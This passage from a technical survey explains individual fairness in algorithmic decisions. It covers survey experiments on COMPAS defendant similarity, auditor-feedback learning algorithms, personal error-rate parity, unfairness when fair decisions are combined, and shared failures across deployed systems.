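None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the features don't matter. For age, a simple 95 percent interval for the difference from the first group runs from about zero to nine percentage points, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person having judged 14 pairs. Effects could also cancel out in the average if some respondents are stricter with one race and others with another.

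The reasoning behind the experiment is also questionable. Nguyen and colleagues argue that when people accept different ratings for two supposedly similar defendants, the measure that matched them must be bad. So if showing people a feature leads more of them to answer "fair", Nguyen and colleagues would treat that as a reason to leave the feature out. But a respondent who accepts the different ratings after learning that one defendant is 20 and the other is 45 seems to regard age as relevant, which is a reason to include it.

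More strikingly, over half of the answers were "fair" even when people saw only criminal history. In one pair, both defendants faced a non-felony violent charge and had 15 previous arrests, and they differed by a single conviction. Either small differences in criminal history matter a great deal to people, or many people don't accept the principle that similar defendants should get similar ratings.

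Respondents could also explain their answers. In 11 of the 13 explanations that mentioned race, the respondent called the ratings unfair and said that race should make no difference or set it aside. But in 41 of the 66 that mentioned age, the respondent used it to justify different ratings, often arguing that a younger person is less mature or has more years left to offend.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a distance for judging risk tools should include age and sex but not race. The experiment can't support this distinction, because it found no significant effect for any of the three. They rely mainly on legal and moral arguments:

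- US courts examine government distinctions by age least strictly, those by sex more strictly and those by race most strictly.
- Age can change the meaning of a criminal record. Two people close to the age of adulthood may have faced different standards of proof, so their records can look more different than their conduct was.
- Rates of violence differ by age and sex. They differ by race too, but Nguyen and colleagues cite research that explains the difference in adolescent violence by the disadvantages of the communities people live in.
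- If two defendants differ only in race and receive opposite ratings, nearly everybody would call that unfair. A distance that includes race might place them far enough apart to miss it.

The last argument is the strongest, but it applies to sex as well. A man and a woman with identical records may get opposite ratings, and this may not count as unfair under a distance that includes sex. Nguyen and colleagues reply that people can reasonably disagree about such a case. But only 17.5 percent of their own respondents thought a risk model should use sex at all, compared with 35.5 percent for age and 6 percent for race.

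Leaving race out also has a drawback, because the distance then can't discount arrests that result from heavier policing. Jung and colleagues allowed their students to discount such arrests.

### How large a gap is acceptable

People who agree that two defendants are similar may still disagree about how close the defendants' scores should be. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked separately about similarity and about acceptable gaps between scores. The largest acceptable gap is called the tolerance.

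First, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data, using profiles that did not show race. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was .549 for the Black pairs and .512 for the white pairs. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If half of all answers were "similar", a kappa of .549 would mean two annotators agreed on about 77 percent of pairs. Shah then fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority's answers for each population.

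Next, 30 Black respondents judged pairs of Black defendants and 30 white respondents judged pairs of white defendants. Each respondent saw 200 pairs that were close under the fitted distance, with a risk score for each defendant, and said whether the gap between the two scores was acceptable. From these 12,000 judgements, Shah estimated the gap that each respondent would accept half the time. The median was .039 (about four percentage points of risk) for Black respondents and .063 (about six points) for white respondents.

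These figures do not establish that the two populations have different standards. A stricter summary, based on 90 percent acceptance, gave medians of .035 and .060, and the 95 percent interval for the difference, −.035 to .075, includes zero. Tolerances varied more within each panel than between the two medians. On the same summary, the middle half of Black respondents had tolerances between .02 and .10, and the middle half of white respondents between .035 and .178. Even a clear difference between the panels would have been hard to interpret, because the two panels judged different defendants. Black respondents might be stricter, or people of any race might be stricter about the pairs that Black respondents judged.

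### Meeting a tolerance without changing a decision

Shah also trained models on the COMPAS data and checked how often they exceeded tolerances of .039 and .063. A model trained with a looser tolerance of .10 did so for 22 percent of similar pairs. There is an easy way to reduce this number, which is to move every score towards one half:

new score = ½ + a × (old score − ½).

When a is 0.1, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.54 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.47. The gaps between scores shrink to a tenth of their size, but every score stays on the same side of 0.5.

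| Model | Similar pairs over the tolerance | Accuracy | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a tolerance of .10 | 22.1% | 68.1% | .2113 |
| Retrained with .039 and .063 | 3.4% | 67.2% | .2183 |
| First model, scores shrunk to a half | 2.0% | 68.1% | .2243 |
| First model, scores shrunk to a tenth | 0% | 68.1% | .2439 |

In the last row, no violations remain among the pairs tested, but a court that detained everyone with a score above 0.5 would still detain exactly the same people as before. For example, if two similar defendants originally scored 0.45 and 0.55, their new scores are 0.495 and 0.505. The gap is now well within the tolerance, but the court would still detain only the second defendant.

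The problem shows up in Brier loss but not in accuracy, which depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls. Brier loss is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would produce a loss of 0.25, and the shrunken scores are almost as uninformative.

The Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues avoids this weakness when it applies to people's actual chances of an outcome. A tolerance for scores protects defendants only if small differences in score lead to small differences in treatment, and a cutoff can turn a small difference in score into a large one in treatment. Shah's test therefore shows that a designer should check both the decisions and the quality of the predictions before accepting a low violation rate. It doesn't show how often the models violated the respondents'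 sense of fairness, because the distance in this test used two COMPAS scores instead of sex and the severity of the charge.

### When two standards apply at once

Shah's main results concern how much a model's scores must change to meet a new standard, measured by the largest change to anybody's score. In one example, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Standard A requires the first two scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and the last two as well. Standard B requires the same of the middle two.

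| Person | Original score | Meeting A | Meeting B | Meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| 4 | 1 | 11/12 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Largest change | | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

Under either standard alone, a gap of 1/3 must shrink to 1/6, which is possible if the two people's scores each move by 1/12. Together, the standards form a chain of three links, each allowing a gap of at most 1/6, so the first and last person's scores can be at most 1/2 apart. Those scores started 1 apart, so at least one of them must move by 1/4 or more.

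Keeping an old rule while adopting a new one can have a similar effect. Suppose the model already had to keep neighbours within 1/3 of each other. Meeting A with the least loss widens the middle gap to 1/2, which breaks the old rule. Meeting both rules leads to a loss of 1/6, twice the loss from meeting A alone.

In longer chains, the required change can grow much faster. With n people, meeting every standard under consideration can require up to n − 1 times the largest change any single standard would require. Positive tolerances limit this multiple, because scores can differ by at most 1 and a long enough chain allows that difference anyway. If every tolerance is at least .039, the multiple can't exceed 25.

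These are worst cases for a fixed list of people. A real pair of standards might conflict very little, and a designer can use Shah's formulas to calculate the trade-off before promising to meet both.

### Whom to ask, and how to combine their answers

Jung and colleagues argue that the people affected by a decision, and experts who know its context, should help define what is fair. Their own respondents were students. They explain that stakeholders such as inmates were hard to reach, and they warn against basing any changes to COMPAS on the results. The other studies questioned former jurors or people recruited online, and Nguyen and colleagues required respondents to have a bachelor's degree. None of them set out to recruit defendants.

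Researchers can reach the people affected more easily in lending, where almost anybody may need credit. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without expertise in AI to choose which features of loan applicants to protect, how to measure fairness for each one, and how much unfairness to accept. They wanted to protect many features that the law doesn't cover. Their limits on unfairness varied from person to person but were stricter than the ones experts usually set, such as a maximum difference of 10 percentage points between groups.

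The form of the question also affects the answer. In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021) asked 90 online workers two kinds of question. When asked directly, most said that race and gender should not affect the decision a defendant receives. When they compared pairs of defendants, their answers on average favoured leniency for women and for non-white defendants. Liberal participants gave race a fairly large weight and conservative ones almost none. A designer who asked only for comparisons would therefore have included race, even though most participants said it should not matter.

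When people disagree, someone has to choose how to combine their answers, and each method favours someone. Shah used a majority vote on similarity, so the minority's views had no effect on the fitted distance. Yaghini and colleagues averaged the weights each participant gave to the features, and also tried a statistical model in which everyone holds a slightly different version of a shared view. The second method gave much more weight to prior offences from the same answers. Either result would also depend on who signed up, and 65 percent of the participants were liberals and 9 percent were African Americans. Yaghini and colleagues advise against settling moral questions by the average opinion of a crowd.

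The weighted average of Jung and colleagues includes minority views but gives them little weight. If only one of 43 respondents asks for a constraint, violating it counts 1/43 as much as violating one that everybody wants. The learner then uses its permitted violations where they improve accuracy most, which may have little to do with whose complaint is best founded. Requiring the model to satisfy everybody avoids this, but in the students' case it made the model about as accurate as a coin toss.

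Another option is to let people negotiate. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) asked 18 potential loan applicants which fairness measures they preferred, then brought them together in teams to agree on a measure. Each team could select an existing measure or define a new one to reconcile its members' preferences. This lets people hear one another's reasons, but a measure that combines several demands may be harder to satisfy than any one of them, as in Shah's example. A team also cannot discuss every pair of applicants in advance, which is one reason to involve judges who see decisions as they are made and object only to those that seem unfair.

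## Learning from an auditor who points out unfair decisions

*Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that learns from a person who reviews its decisions as it makes them and points out the unfair ones. This person's sense of fairness can conflict with the recorded outcomes, so they can object to a decision that meritocratic fairness would allow. Later researchers kept this approach but dropped several of its assumptions. They call the person an auditor.

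### An auditor who flags every unfair pair

The lender in this first version works in rounds.

1. A group of k applicants arrives, and the lender sees their features.
2. The lender gives each applicant a chance of a loan and draws one person at random to receive it.
3. The lender learns how much that person repays, and nothing about the others.
4. The auditor lists every pair whose chances differ by more than the distance between them, without saying by how much.

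The lender guesses the distance between each pair and solves the linear program of Dwork and colleagues with its guesses. If the auditor flags a pair, the lender's guess was too high. If the guess limited the gap and the auditor does not object, the guess was not too high. With a single unknown distance, the lender could use binary search. If the true distance is 0.3, the lender might try 0.5 and hear an objection, try 0.25 and hear none, then try 0.375. Ten answers would determine the distance to within 0.001.

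New applicants arrive in every round, so the auditor's answers help only if the distances between past applicants help predict those between new ones. Gillen and colleagues therefore assume that the distance is a Mahalanobis distance, which leaves at most d² weights to learn for d features. They also assume that expected repayment is a weighted sum of the features.

Under these assumptions, the number of pairs whose gap exceeds their distance by more than ε is at most of the order of

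k² d² log(d/ε),

however long the lender operates. With ten applicants per round, ten features and ε at 0.05, that is about 53,000 pairs, ignoring constants. To keep regret low as well, the lender has to choose a smaller ε the more rounds it plans to run. The number of violations then grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, and regret against the best fair policy grows roughly with √T.

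These bounds hold for any sequence of applicants, so they cover new people as they arrive. But the fairness rule compares only people in the same round. If the lender refuses someone on Monday and approves a similar person on Tuesday, it hasn't violated the rule. Gillen and colleagues argue that a rule across rounds would bind the lender to choices it made before it knew anything about the distance, and that no algorithm could then guarantee both low regret and few violations.

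### One complaint per round

*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, by Bechavod, Jung and Wu, drops the Mahalanobis form and the assumption about repayment, and makes the auditor's job easier. The distance only has to be the same in both directions and never negative, and it may change between rounds.

1. The lender commits to a randomized classifier.
2. A group of k applicants arrives, and the classifier gives each one a chance of a loan.
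3. The auditor reports one pair whose chances differ by more than their distance plus a slack α. If there is no such pair, the auditor reports nothing.
4. The lender learns whether each applicant would repay, including those it rejected, and updates its classifier.

The last step adds an assumption, because the lender in the earlier version saw only the outcome of the person it chose.

The lender no longer tries to learn the distance, and no rule in the family it uses has to be correct. It compares itself with the most accurate single rule in that family that would have drawn no complaint in any round under a slightly smaller slack.

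### How a complaint becomes training data

The method turns each complaint into invented applicants so an ordinary online learning algorithm can handle it. Suppose the lender gives Ana an 80 percent chance of a loan and Ben a 40 percent chance, and the auditor reports the difference as unfair. Ana would repay and Ben would not, but the lender adds copies of both to its training data and labels Ana's copies as defaulters and Ben's as repayers. The table uses three copies of each and shows the expected number of errors under the current rule and under a rule that gives both a 60 percent chance.

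| Training examples | Label | Errors at 80% and 40% | Errors at 60% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Repays | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ben | Defaults | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Three copies of Ana | Defaults | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Three copies of Ben | Repays | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The equal rule is less accurate for the two real applicants but makes fewer errors in total, so an algorithm that only minimizes errors will move towards it. The errors on the copies add up to 3 + 3 × (Ana's chance − Ben's chance), so reducing them means reducing Ana's advantage.

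The copies would also reward the lender for going too far and favouring Ben. But if the same pair came back after that, the auditor would report unfairness in the opposite direction. The new copies would have the opposite labels and cancel the old ones.

The proof needs far more than three copies. If the comparison rule's slack is smaller than the auditor's by ε, each complaint adds at least (k + 1)/ε copies of each of the two people involved. With ten applicants and ε at 0.1, that is 110 copies of each, or 220 invented applicants alongside the ten real ones. The penalty for a violation is then always larger than what the lender could gain by classifying everyone in that round correctly.

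For a family of N rules, one version of the method limits both regret and the number of rounds with a violation to

(C + k) √(T ln N),

where C is the number of copies of each person. With 110 copies, ten applicants per round and 1,000 rules, the limit on violations is useless for the first 100,000 rounds, because it exceeds the number of rounds. After 10 million rounds, it guarantees that at most 10 percent had a violation.

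The limit on violations also depends on an assumption that the authors added in 2022, after finding an error in their proof. They assume that the lender does not beat the comparison rule in the rounds without complaints. The assumption is needed because the algorithm keeps a combined score for errors and violations, so unusually accurate decisions in those rounds can make up for violations elsewhere. The lender can beat the comparison rule because it can change its own rule every round, while the comparison rule is fixed and has to satisfy the auditor in all of them. The authors expect the assumption to hold when rounds resemble one another, but the lender can't check it, because it may never learn which rules would have avoided all complaints.

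### From the audited rounds to new people

If applicants come independently from one population, the lender can eventually stop the audits and use the average of the rules it has tried. The average treats a pair very unfairly only if many of the separate rules did. Suppose 10,000 rules exceed the slack on 1 percent of pairs on average. For their average to exceed it by more than 0.1 on some pair, at least 1,000 of the rules must exceed it on that pair, which can happen for at most 10 percent of pairs.

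With enough rounds, the average rule satisfies Rothblum and Yona's relaxed guarantee, which allows a small extra gap and a small share of unfair pairs. As in their bound, halving both margins requires 16 times as much data. The lender no longer needs to know the distance, but the result still depends on the assumption about rounds without complaints.

### Unseen outcomes and disagreeing auditors

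A real lender doesn't find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) changes the protocol to reflect this and replaces the single auditor with a panel.

1. The lender commits to a randomized classifier, and k applicants arrive.
2. The lender draws its decisions at random and learns the outcomes of the people it accepts.
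3. The panel, whose members may change every round, looks at everyone's chances. It reports a pair if at least a chosen share of its members object to that pair.
4. The lender updates its classifier.

To handle the missing outcomes, the algorithm counts every rejection as half an error, whether or not the person would have repaid. It counts an acceptance as no error if the person repays and one error if they default. Accepting someone who repays therefore adds half an error less than rejecting them, and accepting someone who defaults adds half an error more. The true difference is one error in both cases, so the algorithm halves every difference between rules, and the rule with the fewest true errors still ranks first.

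Even when its members disagree, the panel also behaves like a single auditor on each pair of people. Suppose five auditors judge the distance between Ana and Ben to be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and a report needs three objections. The panel will report the pair exactly when the third auditor objects, so it behaves like one auditor who puts them 0.3 apart. A different member may be decisive for another pair.

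Dropping the requirement of a metric is essential here. In the next example, each auditor's distances fit a metric, but the majority's do not.

| | Ana and Ben | Ben and Cara | Ana and Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Auditor 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Auditor 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the pattern from the previous section that no metric can fit. Chouldechova and Roth had asked what to do with such feedback, and these methods can use it.

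Bechavod and Roth also avoid the uncheckable assumption about rounds without complaints. They increase the number of copies as T grows, so even the largest possible reduction in errors can offset violations in only a shrinking share of rounds. This makes their guarantees improve more slowly. The bounds on regret and violations both grow as T^(4/5) for an algorithm that tracks every rule in the family, and as T^(41/45) for a more efficient one. They limit violations among applicants as they arrive, but give no separate result for a rule that the lender uses after the audits end.

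### How quickly the violations become rare

*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) improves these rates by raising the penalty for unfairness after complaints and lowering it when there are none, so the lender doesn't have to guess in advance how strict the auditors will be. The table compares the efficient algorithms, ignoring constants and, in the regret column, logarithms. For the metric-free method, it uses the rate that Bechavod gives. The last column shows the factor by which the number of rounds must grow to halve the guaranteed limit on the share of rounds with a violation.

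| Method | Outcomes seen | Regret | Rounds with a violation | Rounds needed to halve the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillen and colleagues | Person chosen | T^(1/2) | log T | Just over 2 times |
| Metric-free method | Everyone | T^(7/9) | T^(7/9) | 23 times |
| Bechavod and Roth | People accepted | T^(41/45) | T^(41/45) | 2,400 times |
| Bechavod | Everyone | T^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | 16 times |
| Bechavod | People accepted | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) | 64 times |

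The first method, which assumes the Mahalanobis form, has much better guarantees than the methods that don't. But these guarantees are upper limits, and real performance may be better. Giving everyone the same chance avoids all violations, but it makes regret grow in proportion to T. Bechavod leaves open how many violations a lender must accept to keep regret low.

The efficient algorithms also require a lot of computation. They estimate a person's chance of a loan by drawing rules repeatedly, and each draw involves fitting a model to all earlier data. For a million rounds of ten people, with a slack of 0.1 and a 5 percent risk of failure, Bechavod's formula gives about 127,000 draws per round. The metric-free method needs a million. Both methods are efficient only for families of rules that a small set of test cases can tell apart, such as decision lists.

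### What the auditor has to do

The auditor must see each person's chance of a favorable decision, not just the decisions. Bechavod and Roth give the example of a lender that tosses a fair coin to choose between two similar applicants. The lender treats them equally, because each has a 50 percent chance of getting the loan. But only one of them gets it, so an auditor who saw only the decisions would object every time. Rejected applicants and journalists usually see only decisions, which makes it hard for them to act as auditors.

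The auditor must also see everyone in the round and notice at least one violation if one exists. A round of 100 applicants contains 4,950 pairs. An auditor who checks five random applicants sees ten of those pairs, and so has a 0.2 percent chance of seeing any particular pair.

Bechavod allows a panel of auditors to use any voting rule in which an extra objection can never cancel a report, such as reporting a pair if auditor 3 objects or if at least four of the five auditors do. A member who can't trigger a report alone has to list every pair they object to, not just one. Otherwise, three auditors who all object to the same pair might each list a different pair, and the panel would miss the one they agree on.

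Judgements may vary between rounds, but this makes the accuracy guarantee less valuable, because the comparison rule has to satisfy every auditor in every round. The more their views differ, the fewer rules qualify, until perhaps only identical treatment is left. The proofs also don't cover an auditor who objects to two people having equal chances, since no distance could justify that complaint. An auditor therefore can't report that Ben deserves a better chance than Ana.

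All four papers prove theorems and report no experiments in their main text, so they offer no evidence on how well people could do the auditor's job. The disagreements among former jurors and students described earlier suggest it would be difficult.

### What a silent auditor proves

If the auditor is reliable, silence means that no pair in that round had a gap larger than the auditor's distance plus the slack. It doesn't show that larger gaps between the same people would be acceptable. Complaints are just as limited, because the lender can't tell from an objection to chances of 80 and 40 percent whether 70 and 50 would be fair.

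The auditor's silence over many rounds is more informative if the rule stays the same and applicants come independently from one population. Sixty rounds of ten people can be divided into 300 pairs that share no members. If the rule were unfair to more than 1 percent of pairs, an attentive auditor would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding nothing to report.

This calculation depends on the auditor's attention. If the auditor independently misses half of all unfair pairs, the same confidence takes 120 rounds without an objection. The lender can't tell from the silence whether the auditor is missing unfair pairs, so it would have to include some test cases that the auditor ought to flag. Even then, an attentive auditor who considers most people very different from one another will rarely object, however unequal their chances are.

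## Equal error rates for each person across many decisions

Kearns and colleagues remove the need for an auditor to judge how alike two people are by following each person through many decisions. A single decision about Ana is either right or wrong, so it can't give her a meaningful error rate. But if an advertising platform makes 50 yes-or-no predictions about her interests and gets 5 wrong, her error rate is 0.1. If it gets 15 of 50 wrong for Ben, his is 0.3. Average individual fairness requires these rates to be about equal for everyone, and it doesn't need a measure of distance between people or an assumption of realizability.

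The definition tolerates two kinds of error. Write e(x) for person x's error rate over all the tasks the platform may face. The rule is

P(|e(x) − γ| > α) ≤ β,

where x is a randomly drawn person and γ is a common error rate that the algorithm can choose. A person's rate may differ from γ by at most α, except for a share β of people, whose rates may differ by more.

If γ is 0.2 and α is 0.1, Ana's and Ben's error rates are both within α of γ. If α is 0.05, at least one of them has to be an exception, because two rates within α of γ can differ by at most 2α. The guarantee doesn't limit the exceptions' error rates or identify who the exceptions are. If β is 1 percent, 10,000 people in a city of a million could have any error rate.

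### Equal errors or fewer errors

Some rule always satisfies the definition, because if the platform tosses a fair coin for every prediction, everyone's error rate is 0.5, whatever the true answers are. It can also toss a coin for only some predictions, or retrain its model to pay more attention to people like Ben. The table's rates for the retrained model are invented.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Average | Gap |
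|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coin toss for half of the predictions | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Coin toss for all of them | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model retrained with more weight on Ben | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The algorithm looks for models like the one in the last row, which halves the gap while adding much less error than tossing coins. It uses a game between a learner and a reweighter, like the one Jung and colleagues later used, but weights people instead of pairs.

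Ben gains little even from the retrained model, and Ana is worse off. A conference referee for the paper by Kearns and colleagues asked why anyone should want equal error rates rather than low ones. Someone with a high error rate may object to the errors themselves, whether or not other people have fewer. The referee suggested capping each person's error rate instead, and expected the proofs to work for a cap too. But a cap of 0.3 would permit the first row of the table, where Ben suffers three times as many errors as Ana. A designer could require both a cap and equal rates, but some tasks may have no model that satisfies both.

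Another way to help Ben is to learn more about him. *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, a conference poster, proposes "individual error parity" for decision-makers who can choose how much information to collect on each person. They use confidence thresholds to collect more on people who are hard to judge. This works for a single decision, but it relies on the model's confidence being accurate for each person, which a single outcome can't confirm.

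### New people and new tasks

The platform can calculate error rates only for the people and tasks in its data. Kearns and colleagues prove that with enough of both, the guarantee extends to new people from the same population and to new tasks of the same kind.

The platform can apply its existing models to new people, but a new task needs a new model, which the platform can't train without true answers. The algorithm therefore saves the weights it gave to the original people. When a new task arrives, the platform has to find out the answers for those same people, then train models on them with the saved weights. The same referee thought this limited the method's usefulness more than the paper had made clear.

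New tasks also reveal how much of the measured equality was luck. If someone's true error rate is 0.2, the standard error of a rate measured over 50 independent tasks is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.06.

Even if 200 people all had a true error rate of 0.2, on 50 tasks the luckiest would typically have about 3 errors and the unluckiest about 18, so their measured rates would be 0.06 and 0.36. An algorithm that equalizes the measured rates is partly evening out chance differences, which won't carry over to new tasks. Reducing the standard error of each measured rate to 0.01 would take 1,600 tasks.

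The proof requires even more tasks. In the version the referee saw, the number grows in proportion to 1/(α⁴ν⁴), where ν controls how much accuracy the algorithm may lose. The referee found that the method would need thousands of tasks even with α = 0.25 and ν = 0.5, which are too loose to be useful. The formula gives 4,096 before constant factors, and halving α multiplies that by 16.

### An experiment on neighbourhoods

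Kearns and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 neighbourhoods, treating each as an individual. Each of the 50 tasks was to predict a different census variable from 20 features. On the training data, the algorithm combined accuracy and equality better than mixing an accurate model with coin tosses did. But its most equal model had an error rate of almost 0.4 for every neighbourhood. If a rate above 0.3 counts as harmful, as in the referee's example, the model trained only for accuracy would harm the fewest neighbourhoods.

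The first submitted version reported only training results, which cannot show whether the guarantee extends to new people or tasks. After the referee who had suggested the cap objected, the researchers added a test on 200 new neighbourhoods and 25 new tasks. They acknowledge that their theoretical bounds are "vacuous" for so little data, so the test is the only evidence at this sample size. Models with more equal error rates in training also had more equal error rates in the test. The gap between training and test results was much smaller than the theoretical bounds allow, but the referee still considered it significant. An early version of the plot showed a fairness violation above 0.5, and the referee asked whether the model was doing worse than guessing for some individuals.

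Census data also avoid a problem the method would face in practice, because they contain the true answer for every neighbourhood on every task. An advertising platform, for example, doesn't learn whether people would have clicked on ads it never showed them.

### Where the assumptions went

The method relies on assumptions about tasks instead of a measure of distance between people. One assumption is that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones. Suppose 40 of the 50 tasks concern shopping and 10 concern jobs. The platform makes five errors about Cara, all on jobs, and five about Dan, all on shopping, so both have an error rate of 0.1. If jobs later make up half of the tasks and the platform's accuracy for each person on each type of task stays the same, Cara's error rate rises to 0.25 and Dan's falls to about 0.06.

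Even if the mix of tasks never changes, Cara and Dan are treated equally only if all errors matter equally. The platform is wrong about half of the jobs that might suit Cara, while Dan sees a few irrelevant products. A designer could give errors about jobs more weight but would have to choose how much more, which, like a distance, can't be determined from the data.

These assumptions are most plausible in advertising, where one company makes many small decisions about each person. Kearns and colleagues also mention school admissions in New York, where each student applies to several schools. Admissions fit the assumptions less well, because a school doesn't learn how the students it rejected would have done, and a student needs only one place. The method doesn't help a defendant who has only one bail hearing.

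Another referee described the definition as group fairness with groups of one person. That reasonably describes the method's origins, since it calculates a group statistic for each person. But the definition also protects a particular person from bearing most of the errors, which an average over a group can't do.

### Fair decisions that combine unfairly

A person who faces many decisions usually faces many decision-makers. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove that a system may be unfair even if each of its parts satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

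Suppose a website has one advertising slot, and a household goods company outbids an employer whenever both bid. Mia and Noah are equally qualified for the job, so their distance for the job ad is 0. Mia has just had a baby and is more likely to buy household goods, so their distance for that ad is 0.5. The goods company bids for Mia 80 percent of the time and for Noah 30 percent of the time, which its metric allows. The employer bids for each of them 60 percent of the time.

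| | Mia | Noah |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the household ad | 80% | 30% |
| Sees the job ad | 20% × 60% = 12% | 70% × 60% = 42% |
| Household ad, if the site picks an advertiser first | 40% | 15% |
| Job ad, if the site picks an advertiser first | 30% | 30% |

Both companies behave fairly, but Noah is more than three times as likely to see the job ad. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics, some pair of fair advertisers produces this kind of unfairness, whatever rule the website uses to choose between them. They also cite Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that competition for the attention of certain demographics can lead a platform to deliver job ads unevenly even when the employer intends them to be gender-neutral.

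The last two rows show a remedy. The website first picks one advertiser at random, here with equal chances, and then lets only that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. Each advertiser's gaps shrink in proportion, so both stay fair. However, the slot is empty more often. Mia's chance of seeing any ad falls from 92 to 70 percent, and Noah's from 72 to 45 percent.

Monitoring group averages may not solve the problem. If the employer notices that it reaches too few women and raises its bids for all women, it will mostly reach those whom the goods company doesn't want. The overall rates for men and women can then match while mothers still rarely see the job ad. The employer may not be allowed to collect the parenthood data that would reveal this.

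College admissions can be unfair without any competition between tasks. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, and each of five colleges independently admits one with a 20 percent chance and the other with a 10 percent chance. Every college is fair. But their chances of getting into at least one are

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% and 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%,

a gap of 26 points. The gap eventually closes as the number of colleges grows, but at 20 colleges it is still about 11 points. Dwork and Ilvento show that the problem doesn't arise when chances are high. If a system is already fair and gives everyone at least an even chance of one place, adding another fair college that admits everyone with at least an even chance keeps it fair.

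Equal personal error rates can also hide this difference. Suppose a student who deserves a place at all five colleges gets into two, and a student who deserves a place at three gets into none. Both have three errors in five decisions, but only the first can attend college. The difference shows up in the share of deserved places that each student was denied, which is 60 percent for the first and 100 percent for the second.

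Decisions made in stages can go wrong even more easily. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, consider a company that hires a team and later decides which members to promote. Suppose four equally good candidates form two possible teams, and the company tosses a coin to decide which to hire. It then promotes everyone if it hired the first team and nobody if it hired the second. All four have a 50 percent chance of being hired, and the company treats teammates identically, so separate audits of hiring and promotion would find nothing wrong. But two candidates have a 50 percent chance of promotion and the other two have none. The researchers propose choosing teams so that similar candidates have similar chances of ending up in each kind of team. *From Models to Systems* (2024) extends work on such pipelines to recommender systems, where one stage selects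 items and another decides which to show.

### When the same people fail everywhere

A company's average error rate can also hide how its errors fall on people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each rejects a different two, everyone gets at least two offers. Each company's error rate is 20 percent in both cases, but the highest error rate for any candidate is 100 percent in the first and 33 percent in the second. Average individual fairness would detect this difference if somebody could see all three companies' decisions.

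Toups and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial systems that recognize speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of texts. On recordings of spoken digits, three systems had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 percent. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7 percent of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9 percent. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate, here almost five, as a measure of how much systems concentrate their failures. In all eleven datasets, the systems failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Improving one system did little to reduce shared failures, because on average only 10 percent of its gains came on cases that both of the others got wrong.

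Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied decisions on 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics, to screen people with online games. The vendor recommended against 42 percent of applications on average. If each decision were independent, about 3 percent of people with four applications would be turned down every time, but 10 percent were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were turned down every time.

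One likely reason is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so a bad session could affect many applications. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but people applying to a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring their risk of failing all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

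A vendor like this could in principle equalize personal error rates, because it makes decisions about the same people for many employers. But Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done in the jobs, so they could count rejections but not errors. Most applicants in the data also submitted only one application, and a personal error rate has to be averaged over several decisions.

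*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that sharing an algorithm doesn't necessarily leave more people unemployed. If firms rank candidates identically and hire in turn, the second firm chooses from those the first didn't hire, so someone rejected by one firm may still get a job at another. Without evidence to the contrary, we should expect about as many people to be unemployed as when firms use different algorithms, though not the same people. This argument applies to firms that hire until they fill their places. It is weaker for a screening model with a fixed pass mark, because an applicant below the mark doesn't move up when others find jobs.

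## Statistical guarantees for very many overlapping groups

A designer can also average over groups but require fairness for a very large number of them, including small, overlapping ones. This brings fairness closer to individuals without following each person through many decisions. Chouldechova and Roth thought this approach promising. Two teams independently developed versions of it in 2017. One version equalizes rates across the groups, and the other makes predictions accurate within each group.

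### Equal rates in every subgroup

Kearns and colleagues consider every group that a simple rule can define using protected attributes, such as race, sex and disability. If a rule can require any combination of 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are 262,144 groups. A collection like this would include the blue men whom the classifier jailed in the opening example. The collection can't include every possible group, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong.

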